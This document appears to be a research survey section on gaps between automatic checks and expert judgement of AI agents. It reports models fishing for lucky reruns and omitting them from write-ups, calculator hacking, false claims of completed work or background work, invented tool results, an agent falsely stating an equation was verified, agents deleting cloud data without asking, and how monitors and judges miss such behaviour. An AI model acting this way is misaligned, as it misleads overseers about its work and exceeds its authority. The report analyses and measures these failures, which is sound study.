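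The two agents surveyed the literature, repaired faulty machines, ran hundreds of experiments and typeset complete papers, but the reviewers rejected both papers. The personas paper scored 2 out of 6 and the other scored 1 out of 6. David Africa, who reviewed the personas paper, found the choice of experiments bizarre and thought the agent had made choices after seeing results. Viet Nguyen objected that the other agent had tried only a few signals from inside the model before concluding that no such signal could work.

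Both agents started with hypotheses that the reviewers considered reasonable, but abandoned them after small, weak experiments. The personas agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent ruled out six approaches within 14 hours and never changed direction again, although it had 110 hours left. Each finished with more than half of its model budget unspent. When the researchers repeated the second question with GPT-5.6 Sol, it used up its budget in just over two days and also produced nothing new.

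The agents could request automatic reviews of their drafts. The most lenient reviewer recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents cited its verdict in their final reports. A stricter reviewer, a model given only the finished paper and a conference review form, never recommended acceptance in 15 rounds. Its reviews included many of the faults that human reviewers later raised, but listed them alongside minor complaints, and the agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats. A developer who relied on the lenient reviewer would have passed work that experts rejected. The stricter reviewer reached the right verdict, but Kirgis and colleagues had only two papers to test it on, both bad, so they couldn't establish whether it could tell good papers from bad ones or simply rejected everything.

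The study found no significant reward hacking in the agents' logs and code. The agents dropped their more marketable claims when the evidence went against them, and the coordinating agent caught all five cases in which a sub-agent misreported a result. Some coauthors thought that settling early on a negative result resembled reward hacking. The agents had to submit a paper, which may have encouraged them to write up a negative finding.

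### Write-ups that overstated the results

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of processor time each to invent a training technique that would improve a numerical score. Epoch AI compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper that introduced SDPO. On a generous assessment, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain. Epoch AI lowered the figure to 15% after accounting for the method's slower training and excluding the effect of repeated runs. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

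Both models reported better results than these. They had repeated almost identical training runs, which gives a useless method more chances of a lucky score. If a method has no effect on average and its score varies between runs with a standard deviation of one point, the best of five runs will show an average gain of about 1.2 points, and the best of ten about 1.5. Fable 5 described its own reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left its reruns out. Owen and Bye consider this likely reward hacking, though they don't rule out confusion.

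The write-ups also gave long descriptions of mechanisms that had little effect, and they barely acknowledged earlier methods the models had drawn on. Few of the sentences were false, so a reader who checked them one by one could have missed how little the models had achieved.

GPT-5.6 Sol behaved differently in the repeat of the table-data experiment, where it recorded its hypotheses in advance and reported a negative finding. This may be because Epoch AI's task supplied a score that reruns could inflate, while the table-data task asked for a paper that reviewers would judge as a whole. This explanation is tentative because each observation comes from very few runs, and the instructions differed.

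### Whether a cited page supports the claim

Research reports also have citations, which readers take as a sign that the writer consulted evidence. Software can check that a link works, but someone has to read the page to check that it supports the sentence. In 2023 Nelson Liu, Tianyi Zhang and Percy Liang had people check this for four search engines that wrote answers with citations. Citations fully supported only about half of the sentences, and about a quarter of the citations did not support their sentence. These systems are long out of date and the readers were not subject experts, so the figures are weak evidence about current agents.

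An audit of a report's sourcing has to measure both how many citations are accurate and how many claims are supported. A report with one accurate citation and 20 unsupported claims would get a perfect score if the auditor checked only the citations. Judging what a source establishes may also require an expert. For example, a trial that counted hospital visits is relevant to the claim that a drug prevents deaths, but it doesn't support that claim.

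An agent can support its claims with citations and still do poor research, for example by copying its sources, which *DR Tulu*'s citation reward encouraged. Checking the citations in a paper also doesn't reveal missing ones, such as citations to the earlier methods that Epoch AI's agents hardly acknowledged. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, the agents' papers had 16 and 36 references, while the original authors' papers had 52 and 69. More references alone would not have improved the agents' papers, but the reviewers also found little in them that went beyond existing work.

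### Distinguishing a learned habit from other causes

A faulty training reward is one possible reason that work passes an automatic check but fails an expert review. The reward may have taught the agent to satisfy checks instead of doing tasks. The agent may also lack the skill, or the expert may have expected something nobody had asked for, such as a project's naming conventions. These explanations predict different results when a researcher changes one thing about the task.

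| Change | Agent learned to satisfy checks | Agent lacks the skill | Nobody stated the requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| State the missing requirement | Little improvement unless the check covers it | Little improvement | Large improvement |
| Supply the method | Little improvement | Large improvement, unless the agent can't carry it out | Little improvement |
| Describe a different check for the same task | Work changes to suit the new check | Little change | Little change unless the description reveals the requirement |

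Unstated requirements probably explain part of the gap in software. METR expects that better prompting could resolve many of the code quality problems, but did not test this. OpenAI points out that the tasks in such benchmarks come from long exchanges between people, so the description, the adopted code and the tests don't always match. Tests can therefore be too strict and reject good work. This seems to have been rare in METR's sample. Maintainers reviewed changes that had failed the tests for 27 faults, and found a valid change for only one of those faults.

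The research papers are harder to explain this way. The agents were given explicit limits on length and exploration time, acknowledged them at first, and later broke them. A lack of skill fits these failures better, and it also fits Epoch AI's follow-up tests. Two newer models had probably encountered SDPO in training, and Fable 5 was given the paper's text in a separate trial, yet none of them matched the original result. Fable 5.1 tried to implement the technique but abandoned it after several disappointing experiments.

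Agents have also been improving by experts' standards. In the Remote Labor Index, human evaluators compare agents' freelance work with a paid professional's. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the best agent matched or beat the professional on 2.5% of projects when the index began, and Fable 5 did so on 15.8%. Better software around the models contributed to the rise, so it may not all come from better models.

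Records of agents' work provide the clearest evidence that they try to pass the check. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, the model's time horizon was about 11 hours if attempts to cheat counted as failures and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. METR considers neither figure reliable, but the difference shows how much a score can depend on how cheating is counted. It doesn't show that a training reward taught the model to cheat. A developer could investigate that by having experts review work from saved versions of a model from a single training run. If test scores rose while expert acceptance stayed flat or fell, the reward would be a likely cause. The increase in unfixed faults between Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet resembles this pattern, but the two models differ in many ways, and 3.7 Sonnet may have passed the tests on harder problems.

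A reward can also leave an agent without a skill. If training rewards passing tests but never readable code, the agent gets no practice in writing readable code and may lose some of the ability it had. Asking for readable code then wouldn't help much, because the agent would lack the skill to write it.

### Disagreement and polish

Experts often disagree. Kirgis and colleagues cite two experiments in which NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, gave the same submissions to two committees. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a rerun.

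Such disagreement can't explain METR's result, because the same maintainers also judged the human-written changes. There were only 47 human-written changes, so their 68% acceptance rate has a margin of error of about 13 points, but even 55% would be well above the agents' 38%. METR also tried a looser standard, counting a change as good if it was more than 80% of the way to being mergeable. About 85% of the human-written changes met that standard, but the agents' adjusted scores were still about half their test scores.

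The comparison favours the human authors in other ways. Their changes had passed one review, often after revision, while the agents had a single attempt without feedback. Maintainers may also have recognised some of the adopted changes. The gap therefore overstates how far agents fall short of people working under the same conditions, but it still fairly measures how much the tests overstate the readiness of the agents' code.

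The reviews of the research papers had no human baseline. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had their own answers to the questions, which may have made them harsher. However, their scores were near the bottom of the scale, and ordinary disagreement is more likely to explain a borderline rejection than scores that low.

Experts can also reward polish, much as the evaluators in the approval-training experiment accepted more wrong answers once the model had learned to argue convincingly. In the 2023 citation audit, the search engines whose answers people found more useful tended to have less accurate citations. A reviewer with this bias accepts too much work, so the true gap would be larger than the measured one. Reviewers could also reject good work because it is hard to read, since both reviewers of the research papers complained about dense prose. However, Nguyen's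 objection was that the conclusion did not follow from the experiments, which better prose would not have fixed.

In Epoch AI's test, GPT-5.6 Sol did not mention the reruns in its write-up. The researchers found them because they also had the transcripts of its work. More expertise would not have been enough to catch the reruns without the transcripts.

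## Records of deployed systems

Developers also keep records of what their models do for ordinary users, in work that no researcher designed as a test. These records are large enough to measure how often a model makes false claims about its work. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, June 2026) analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, with four OpenAI models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. The researchers, who work at OpenAI, mainly wanted to predict a new model's behaviour before its release, and they checked their predictions by measuring how often the released models misbehaved.

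### Replaying real conversations

Suppose OpenAI is about to replace GPT-5.2 with GPT-5.4. Software removes identifying details from recent GPT-5.2 conversations, and the researchers choose user messages from them at random. They keep each conversation only up to the chosen message and have GPT-5.4 write the next reply. A judge model, GPT-5 Thinking, checks each new reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, with separate instructions for each kind. The share of replies it flags is the forecast. After the release, the same judge checks a sample of GPT-5.4's real replies, and the researchers compare the two rates.

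Eleven of the 20 kinds concern content that OpenAI disallows, such as harassment. Most of the other nine concern dishonesty, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task. For these nine, the judge also reads the model's written reasoning, which can reveal that a false statement was not an honest mistake.

Replaying real conversations largely avoids the problem that models recognise tests. Asked to sort transcripts of its own work, GPT-5.2 classed 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as evaluations, compared with at least 98.9% of transcripts from each group of conventional tests. It reasoned about its oversight in 0.12% of real replies and 0.08% of simulated ones, but in 76% of its attempts at reward-hacking tests.

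Across three releases, the typical forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, so a forecast for a real rate of 10 would have been about 15 or 6.7. For GPT-5.4, the researchers registered forecasts before the release, revised them after improving the simulation, and finalized the revisions before looking at the real rates. Overall, these forecasts were no more accurate than assuming that every rate would stay the same as with GPT-5.2. But they were more accurate in eight of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, which are the categories a developer most needs to predict.

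### A browser used as a calculator

From GPT-5.1 on, OpenAI's models sometimes used the browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if they had performed a search, which the researchers call calculator hacking. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary of the study, classes it as a form of reward hacking. In GPT-5.1 it was more common than any other misaligned behaviour the study measured in these models.

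Calculator hacking resembles the empty call in the worked example, because the log shows browser use although the model has looked nothing up. It would look like ordinary use in a count of browser calls or a measure of how heavily an agent relies on one tool. Some of these calls may still contribute to the answer, since a question can require arithmetic. In those cases, the only fault is that the model presents the arithmetic as a search.

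The rate was 11.0 per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.2 and 35.2 for GPT-5.4. In samples of about 200,000 and 700,000 conversations, these rates would give roughly 22 and 250 cases, so the increase is probably not due to chance.

The researchers also tested whether they could have discovered the behaviour before users encountered it. They used an automated audit to search simulated GPT-5.1 replies for kinds of misbehaviour not yet on their list, and it found calculator hacking. This is encouraging, but they ran the audit after GPT-5.1's release, and the behaviour was relatively common.

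Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, repeated the simulation with about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from 2023 and 2024. GPT-5.1 used calculator hacking about as often in these conversations as it had with real users. It can't have copied the behaviour from the older models' replies, because the behaviour first appeared with GPT-5.1. This suggests that GPT-5.1 already had the habit, whereas many of the agents in Vaid's experiments cheated because they saw another agent do it.

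The study doesn't identify a training reward that produced the habit. Sheahan and Carroll write that the model "learned to invoke search superficially". OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) lists it among deceptive behaviours as "Uses Calculator Tool to Avoid Citations". These phrases attribute the habit to learning and suggest what it achieves, but they don't specify which behaviour was rewarded. An outsider can't check from the rates alone whether the habit is reward hacking, as OpenAI classifies it.

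### Why the forecast was too low

Calculator hacking was forecast to fall from 11.0 per 100,000 replies in GPT-5.2 to 1.7 in GPT-5.4. The actual rate rose to about 21 times the forecast. Assuming no change would have underestimated it by a factor of only 3.2.

Users might have brought different requests to GPT-5.4 than to GPT-5.2, or the simulation might have run the model differently from the live service. To separate these explanations, Williams and colleagues replayed conversations from GPT-5.4's own live traffic and had GPT-5.4 write the replies again in the simulation. If *s* is the rate of calculator hacking in this rerun, the error splits into two factors:

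*35.2/1.7 = (35.2/s) × (s/1.7)*.

The ratio *35.2/s* compares the live service with the simulation for the same model and the same kind of conversation. The ratio *s/1.7* compares GPT-5.4's simulated replies in conversations from its own traffic with its simulated replies in conversations from GPT-5.2's traffic. The researchers found that with a perfect simulation, the largest error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5. So *s* is at most about 4.3, and GPT-5.4 must have used calculator hacking at least eight times as often in the live service as in the simulation.

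The researchers suspect that the main fault was a difference between the sampling pipeline (the software that runs the model and collects its replies) and the one used for live traffic. They have since fixed this, but they don't explain which difference suppressed the behaviour. The size of the effect is a reason for caution about other tests of tool use, because differences between the test and live environments can almost hide a habit.

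OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that a newer simulation, of GPT-5.6 Sol, produced no calculator hacking. Given the GPT-5.4 forecast, this is only moderate evidence that the behaviour has gone. When OpenAI checked the newer simulation against GPT-5.5's real traffic, the typical error for misaligned behaviour was again a factor of 1.5, and several errors were too large to be noise.

### Other false claims about work

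The study also measured more familiar ways of appearing to work. The table gives rates per 100,000 replies, with the forecast for GPT-5.4 in the last column.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claiming to have completed a task or answered a question without doing so | 256.0 | 259.1 | 281.2 |
| Misstating a tool's results or inventing them | 65.0 | 206.8 | 198.2 |
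| Asking for needless confirmation instead of doing the task | 45.0 | 17.6 | 22.6 |
| Claiming to be working in the background | 16.0 | 8.3 | 12.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 35.2 | 1.7 |

False claims of completion occurred in about one reply in 390 for both models. The difference between them is too small to be meaningful, because GPT-5.2's figure is based on roughly 500 cases and has a standard error of about 11. The behaviours did not all change in the same direction. Claims to be working in the background and needless requests for confirmation became less common, while misstated tool results became three times as common.

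The forecast for misstated tool results was nearly exact, although this category also depends on tools. It came from GPT-5.4's replies in conversations that people had held with GPT-5.2, so a change in what users asked for can't explain most of the increase. GPT-5.4 seems to have been more prone to misstating results than GPT-5.2. Comparing both models in the same simulation would be firmer evidence, because simulating conversations can also raise or lower rates. OpenAI adopted that comparison for GPT-5.6.

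Even then, we could not tell from the rate why the model changed. A training reward might have accepted reports of tool results without checking them. GPT-5.4 might also have used tools more often, which would give it more opportunities to misstate a result. Because the rates count all replies, including those that involve no tool, a model that used tools twice as often and misstated the same share of results would have double the rate per 100,000 replies.

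OpenAI also adjusts models after release, for example by changing the instructions that accompany every conversation. Williams and colleagues found that for the typical category, the rate varied more during one model's deployment than between successive models. Their data can't separate the effect of such adjustments from that of changes in what users asked.

Replaying conversations could help connect a behavior's rate to a reward if a developer compared two versions of a model that differed only in that reward, as in the experiments with planted flaws. The published comparisons are between successive releases, which differ in many other ways.

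### An equation that nobody had verified

The ChatGPT study leaves out coding agents, which are harder to replay because they edit files and send requests to other systems. An unreleased agent that repeated a real session on live systems could do the damage the researchers want to forecast. Williams and colleagues therefore use another language model to simulate the tool results. This model has access to the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of earlier tool calls and read-only versions of network services.

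They tried this on about 120,000 Codex coding sessions by OpenAI employees. A judge model received a real and a simulated continuation of the same session and had to identify the real one. Without the extra material, the simulated continuation passed as real 11.6% of the time. With all of it, the figure was 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from random guessing.

Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI used such simulations to compare it with GPT-5.5. Sol more often took actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. OpenAI found an increase of similar size when it monitored Sol's real use inside the company, although it describes the absolute rates as low.

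The card describes a case from internal use in which Sol edited a research draft to say that an equation had been computed and verified. According to the summary by OpenAI's monitoring model, Sol did this "even though it knew it had not." When challenged, Sol found that the script had assigned the known target value instead of obtaining it from the integral.

The script resembles a program that hard-codes the answers expected by a test. Its output would have matched the known target perfectly, so the problem was visible only in the code. The published evidence is a two-sentence summary without the session itself, so readers can't check the monitor's judgement that Sol knew the claim was false. That judgement presumably relied on Sol's written reasoning.

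OpenAI suspects that cheating and fabricated research results of this kind come partly from Sol's greater persistence when it uses the most reasoning. It has also observed that the effects can be stronger when the standing instructions emphasise persistence. This would explain how a model that keeps trying to finish a task might claim success, but the card doesn't connect the case to a particular reward.

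The same card forecasts about 30% fewer false claims of completion in ChatGPT from Sol than from GPT-5.5. Sol may therefore be more honest than GPT-5.5 about its work in ordinary chat but more likely to overstep as a coding agent. Its successor, Astra, seems to have improved as a coding agent. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that, in a simulation on more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as Sol.

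### What users notice and report

OpenAI also searches its records for failures by looking at how users react. In *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, Sheahan (2026) had AI judges find conversations in which the user's mood worsened and then decide whether the model had done something wrong. These conversations were about twice as likely as others to contain a breach of OpenAI's published rules for its models.

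In one record, the assistant repeatedly promised to work in the background and gave delivery times. The user waited for several hours, became frustrated and asked where the work was. The assistant then contradicted its earlier progress reports and admitted that it could not do what the user had asked. This user had an obvious reason to complain because nothing arrived, but a user who receives a plausible report with a false result may be satisfied.

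People outside the company can't sample its traffic, but they can collect public complaints. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* presents 3,607 reports of misbehaving agents, taken from bug reports on GitHub and posts on the forums Hacker News and LessWrong. The collectors also gathered posts from X and records from the AI Incident Database, but left these out of the published set because of licensing and X's rules on republishing posts.

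A language model sorted the reports into categories, and the published set includes only those it labelled with a confidence of at least 0.9. Despite the project's name, only 217 reports, or 6.0%, have the label "reward hacking". Faking a metric accounts for 87 labels and tampering with tests for 45. Together, these three labels cover less than 10% of the reports. The most common label, at 43.4%, is "overeagerness", and 17.2% of the reports describe destructive actions.

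The low share doesn't show that reward hacking is rare, because a user is much more likely to notice and report a deleted folder than a test that the agent quietly weakened. Programmers are also overrepresented in the sources, and they can inspect an agent's work better than most people. The collection can't be used to calculate a failure rate, since nobody knows how many sessions the reports came from, and an increase in reports could simply mean that more people were using agents.

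The labels are also weak because the classifier works from the poster's account. Reward Hacking in the Wild describes its contents as "Reports, not verified events." A high confidence score means that the description was easy to categorise, not that the event happened as described. A post reporting that an agent disabled a failing test rarely has enough information to tell whether training had rewarded that behaviour, the agent had misunderstood the request, or the test was wrong.

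The project also rates 40.7% of the incidents as causing no real damage and 3.4% as severe. These proportions cover only incidents that people chose to post about, so the collection is more useful as a source of examples. A developer could turn the examples into new categories and measure how often each occurs in a representative sample of traffic.

### What the records miss

Rare failures may never appear in a sample. OpenAI doesn't expect its simulations to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A company with hundreds of millions of users could still have many such cases every day.

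Setting a limit is harder for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet. Williams and colleagues assumed that their audit would catch any new kind that appeared at least ten times in a sample of 700,000 replies. A behaviour that appears 20 times on average in samples of that size would appear fewer than ten times in only 0.5% of them. This gives a detection threshold of 20 in 700,000, or about 2.9 per 100,000. The audit found no new kind in GPT-5.4's real traffic, but the threshold holds only if the assumption is correct. The main evidence for the assumption is that the audit found calculator hacking, which was much more common.

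The ChatGPT sample also excludes much of the traffic in which people do serious work. It leaves out ChatGPT Enterprise accounts, Codex, software that calls the models directly, temporary chats, users who don't allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models, and conversations with attached files. A request to reconcile two spreadsheets would therefore usually be missing. The rate of false completion claims could be higher or lower in the excluded work.

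Evidence from WildChat suggests that ordinary chats are a poor guide to agentic work. Sheahan and Carroll identified six categories of behavior they considered most relevant to agents, including false claims of completion, misstated tool results and calculator hacking. Predictions from the public chats had errors about 37 times as large for these categories as for the others. Calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 was an exception.

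Judge models also make mistakes, and even a very low rate of false alarms matters when the behaviour is rare. If a judge wrongly flags one honest reply in 10,000, it adds 10 false cases per 100,000 replies, which is more than the measured rate for GPT-5.4's claims of background work (8.3 per 100,000). OpenAI warns that its labels may be imprecise for uncommon behaviours. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) adds that removing identifying details may have made some replies look fabricated, and that this may have affected GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 differently. Such an error can distort the comparison between two models as well as their individual rates.

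A judge can also miss misbehaviour, especially of an unfamiliar kind. For the GPT-5.5 card, OpenAI tested its monitor for coding agents on 21 real transcripts that people had rated as serious. The monitor rated them as serious 97.6% of the time. When the researchers removed the relevant kind of misbehaviour from the monitor's instructions, it rated fewer than half of them as serious, though it still gave 95% at least the next rating down. At the time, people mainly reviewed cases that the monitor rated as serious, so they might have missed many new kinds of failure.

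Many of the judgements depend on the model's written reasoning. For example, the judge counts a statement as a fabricated fact only if the reasoning indicates that the model did not believe it. If a later model writes down fewer such admissions, its measured rate can fall even if it is no more honest. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning. This could explain part of the fall in serious flags, although Astra also did better than Sol on OpenAI's other tests of whether agents stay within their authority.

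Finally, records don't show errors that nobody checked for and that don't appear in the model's reasoning. The judge in the ChatGPT study looks for signs of dishonesty in a single reply and doesn't redo the work, so it may accept faulty code that the model believed was correct, or a citation to a page that doesn't support the claim. Sol re-examined its script only after somebody challenged the equation. If nobody had, and Sol's reasoning had contained no trace of the problem, the draft would probably have been recorded as completed work.

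## What reliance on one tool or source reveals

A log of tool calls can reveal an agent's habits even when nobody has checked its work. Suppose a research agent receives 100 requests. Some need a recent fact, some need a calculation, and others need only a rewrite, but the agent runs exactly one search for each. Since its behaviour doesn't vary with the requests, something else is probably causing it, and the training reward is an obvious candidate.

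Training favours the easiest behaviour that earns the reward, such as one trivial query per request when any search counts. That query earns the reward on every task, so training reinforces it more often than a skill that suits only one kind of task. A faulty reward can therefore produce a narrow routine, though such routines can also have other causes.

### Measuring concentration

The simplest measure is the most-used tool's share of all calls. Researchers also count the unique tools in each rollout. A third measure, the effective number of tools, uses every tool's share. It is *exp(H)*, where *H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ* is the entropy of the shares *pᵢ*, and it equals *n* when an agent uses *n* tools equally.

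An agent that divides its calls among four tools in shares of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 has an entropy of 1.28 and an effective number of 3.6. An agent with one share of 0.97 and three of 0.01 has an entropy of 0.17 and an effective number of 1.2. Both agents use four tools over the whole log, so counting the tools used would not distinguish them.

These measures don't reflect what the tasks required. A developer can account for this by also calculating the average entropy within each kind of task and converting it to an effective number in the same way. Suppose there are four equally common kinds of task, each with a different best tool.

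| Agent | Effective tools overall | Effective tools within a kind of task | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the best tool for each task | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Picks a tool at random | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Always searches | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A ratio of 1 means knowing the kind of task doesn't help predict which tool the agent will use. The random agent looks as diverse as the skilled one, but like the agent that always searches, it doesn't choose its tool based on the task.

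### A tool that training discarded

*Diversity Over Frequency* tracked tool use across several training runs of Mini-o3, a 7-billion-parameter agent that could zoom in on part of a photograph. The researchers trained it on 1,200 questions about spatial relationships, such as which of two objects is higher, and tested it on 5,250 multiple-choice questions, with eight answers to each. Before training, it answered 54.5% of the test questions correctly.

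| Training | Rollouts with a call, start → end | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for correct answers | 20% → 2% | 59.2% |
| The same, tool banned | 0% → 0% | 58.1% |
| Bonus for calls in correct answers | 20% → 100% | 59.9% |
| Encouragement of varied output | 20% → 3% | 62.9% |
| The same, tool banned | 0% → 0% | 57.8% |

When the agent was rewarded only for correct answers, it almost stopped using the tool while its accuracy rose. The reward didn't penalize tool calls, and the researchers excluded rollouts that ran out of turns so that long attempts would not count as failures. They suspect that training favors direct answers because they take fewer steps, but they don't establish this.

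The bonus increased tool use but hardly changed accuracy. The agent trained with it made about three times as many crops per question as the one trained without it, but its crops of the same image overlapped just as much, so it was mostly looking at the same places again. On a separate test of depth perception, accuracy fell from 77.6% before training to 74.5% after training with the bonus, and to 76.7% after training without it.

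The best run encouraged variety in everything the model wrote. Whenever the entropy of its next-token probabilities fell below a target, training added a term that favoured higher entropy. Tool use still faded, but the same encouragement did not help when the researchers banned the tool. They conclude that early crops taught the agent something it could later use without cropping. Encouraging variety for only the first 60 training steps gave 62.5%, which supports this explanation.

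The small differences in the table are less informative because a model judged the answers, and it sometimes disagreed with human checkers. In samples of 128 answers, they disagreed on 2.3% for the agent without the bonus and 6.3% for the agent with it. Errors of that size could account for the 0.7-point gain from the bonus, but are less likely to account for the 5.1-point gap between encouraging variety with the tool and without it.

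The same pattern appeared in an experiment with medical images and several kinds of tool. Accuracy was 46.3% with the ordinary reward, 47.2% with a bonus that drove tool use to nearly 100%, and 48.8% with varied output. In both experiments, ranking the runs by tool use would have put the one with the bonus first, although it was not the most accurate.

### Agents that settle on one routine

In *Small Model as Master Orchestrator*, Yuan, Xiong and colleagues (2026) studied their 4-billion-parameter model, ParaManager, which splits a problem into parts and sends them to larger models and tools, with up to four calls at once. They warn of path collapse, in which the agent commits early to a few familiar sequences of tools. In a run without a reward for diversity, the number of unique tools per rollout fell quickly and stayed low, and accuracy levelled off sooner and at a lower level than in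 a run with it.

With the full reward, the four most-used tools had shares of 24.7%, 21.1%, 20.4% and 18.1%. The effective number of tools was therefore at least 4.9, no matter how the remaining 15.7% was divided. Calls to the three larger models split almost evenly, at 34.2%, 33.1% and 32.6%. Yuan and colleagues take this even split as a sign that the agent exploits the models' different strengths. Restricting the agent to one model did lower its average score, from 70.5% to 65.5%.

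But an agent that chose among the three models at random would also split its calls evenly. The models differ widely at competition mathematics, where one scores 70% by itself and another 30%. ParaManager's instructions also suggest sending the same subtask to several models and comparing their answers, which would produce an even split on any problem. The shares would have to vary with the kind of subtask to show that the agent matches models to subtasks.

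The diversity reward is itself a proxy. ParaManager's reward has four components worth up to 1 point each, for a correct answer, correct formatting, diversity and efficiency. Half of the diversity point requires at least three unique tools in the rollout, and the other half requires an average of at least 1.25 calls per round. If a rollout has four rounds with one call each and uses two tools, neither of them Python, adding one trivial Python call to one of those rounds satisfies both conditions. That raises the reward by 1 point, as much as getting the answer right.

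Yuan and colleagues argue that the efficiency reward prevents such padding. It penalises long rollouts and expensive tools, but a direct Python call has a listed cost of zero, so using one as padding would be penalised only if it pushed the rollout over its length target. The thresholds limit the damage, because the diversity reward stops encouraging further calls once every attempt at a problem meets them. The higher final accuracy suggests that many of the additional calls were useful, but it doesn't show whether the third tool in a typical rollout affected the answer.

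An agent can also narrow its choice of tools without any reinforcement learning on its tasks. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TimeClaw*, built an agent that analyses time series such as share prices and temperatures. In an exploration phase, the agent solves practice problems in several ways, compares the errors and writes down lessons for later use, while the underlying model stays the same. The researchers describe a tool-prior collapse, in which the agent relies mostly on a few tools that succeeded early, before it has properly compared the alternatives. They distinguish this from a preference formed after comparison, which is a legitimate result of learning.

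Their remedy hides popular tools at random during exploration. A tool that the agent has used *n* times on a kind of task remains visible with probability

*((1 + m)/(1 + n))^α*,

where *m* is the count for the least-used tool and *α* sets the strength. If *α* is 1, the least-used tool has one use and a favourite has 19, the favourite appears only 10% of the time. Tools that the task requires are always visible.

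On four kinds of task, hiding popular tools reduced the share of calls going to the five most-used tools and led the agent to try more tools early on. The lower share is weak evidence of better exploration, because hiding popular tools reduces their use almost automatically. The accuracy results don't isolate the effect of hiding tools either. Removing the stored lessons raised the error on short weather forecasts from 10.7 to 13.1, but that comparison tests only the lessons. In this case, no reward in the exploration phase could have trained the model to favor a few tools, although its original training may have given it preferences.

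### One source for every question

A research agent may rely on one website for the same reason that it relies on one tool. Some rewards, such as *DR Tulu*'s citation reward, check whether a cited passage supports a claim. This check gives ten claims from one page as much credit as ten claims from ten pages, and one page takes less reading. The three collapse studies count tools, so they don't show whether training narrows the choice of sources in this way.

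A site's share of citations means little without a baseline, because some questions have one proper source. The wording of a law should come from the official text, and a company's reported revenue should come from its accounts. Suppose an agent answers 100 questions about a country's economy with the same number of citations in each answer, and 70% of those citations are to the national statistics office. The office is the only proper source for 20 of the questions, one of four equally good sources for another 40, and irrelevant to the remaining 40.

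An agent that divided its citations evenly among the suitable sites would cite the office 30% of the time (20 points from the first group and 10 from the second), well below the actual 70%. If the agent cites only the office on the first 20 questions, the office's share on the other 80 is 62.5%, compared with an expected 12.5%. Citing only the office on the second group would account for just 50% of the citations on those 80 questions, so the agent must also be citing it on some questions where it has nothing relevant.

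The search engine may be partly responsible when an agent relies heavily on one site. If it lists the same site first for every query, an agent that reads the top result will cite that site regardless of what its training rewarded. A developer should compare the site's share of citations with its share of the agent's search results. Removing the site from the results for a sample of questions is a stronger test. If the answers get worse, the agent was getting something from the site that it couldn't easily replace.

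Counting websites can also mislead. A dozen news sites may carry the same agency report, and one archive may host thousands of independent papers. Grouping citations by the original document or dataset avoids both problems, but somebody has to trace where each claim came from.

### Other causes of the same pattern

Sometimes one tool, or none, is the best choice for nearly every task. *S1-VL* and *Diversity Over Frequency* both describe models that almost stopped using an image tool. The reward in *S1-VL* discouraged calls. In *Diversity Over Frequency*, the reward depended only on the answer, and accuracy improved as calls disappeared. The tool-use curves would look much the same, but measuring accuracy with and without the tool, and on questions that need it, would help distinguish the two cases.

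An agent may also abandon a tool because it never learned to use it. Yuan and colleagues found that ParaManager needed worked examples before reinforcement learning. Without them, its early calls often failed because they were malformed, and it drifted towards answering in one turn without tools. Fixing the reward would not have helped much, because the agent rarely produced a successful call for the reward to reinforce.

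The mix of training questions can affect tool use as much as the reward does. Cui and colleagues rewarded only correct answers in each run but varied the mix of questions. When they began reinforcement learning without questions that a tool could help with, the final agent called a tool on 1.2% of test questions. It called one on 83.4% when they left out questions where tools do harm, and on 6.9% when they gave those questions four times their usual weight.

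Training can also break down. In *Why Multi-Step Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Collapses and How Supervisory Signals Fix It*, Hao, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained two small models on 300 problems that require a series of tool calls. Partway through, the smaller model's performance suddenly fell to nearly zero. The model had begun to write the marker that opens a tool call and then the marker that ends its turn, with nothing in between. Training had made these markers so probable that the model wrote them in place of anything else.

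The model still performed reasonably well with a different tool-call format, so it had not lost the underlying skill. Training on good examples before reinforcement learning made the smaller model's run stable. The larger model sometimes still collapsed, but only after reaching a higher score. Alternating between the two kinds of training also improved stability, but somewhat worsened performance on unfamiliar formats and subjects.

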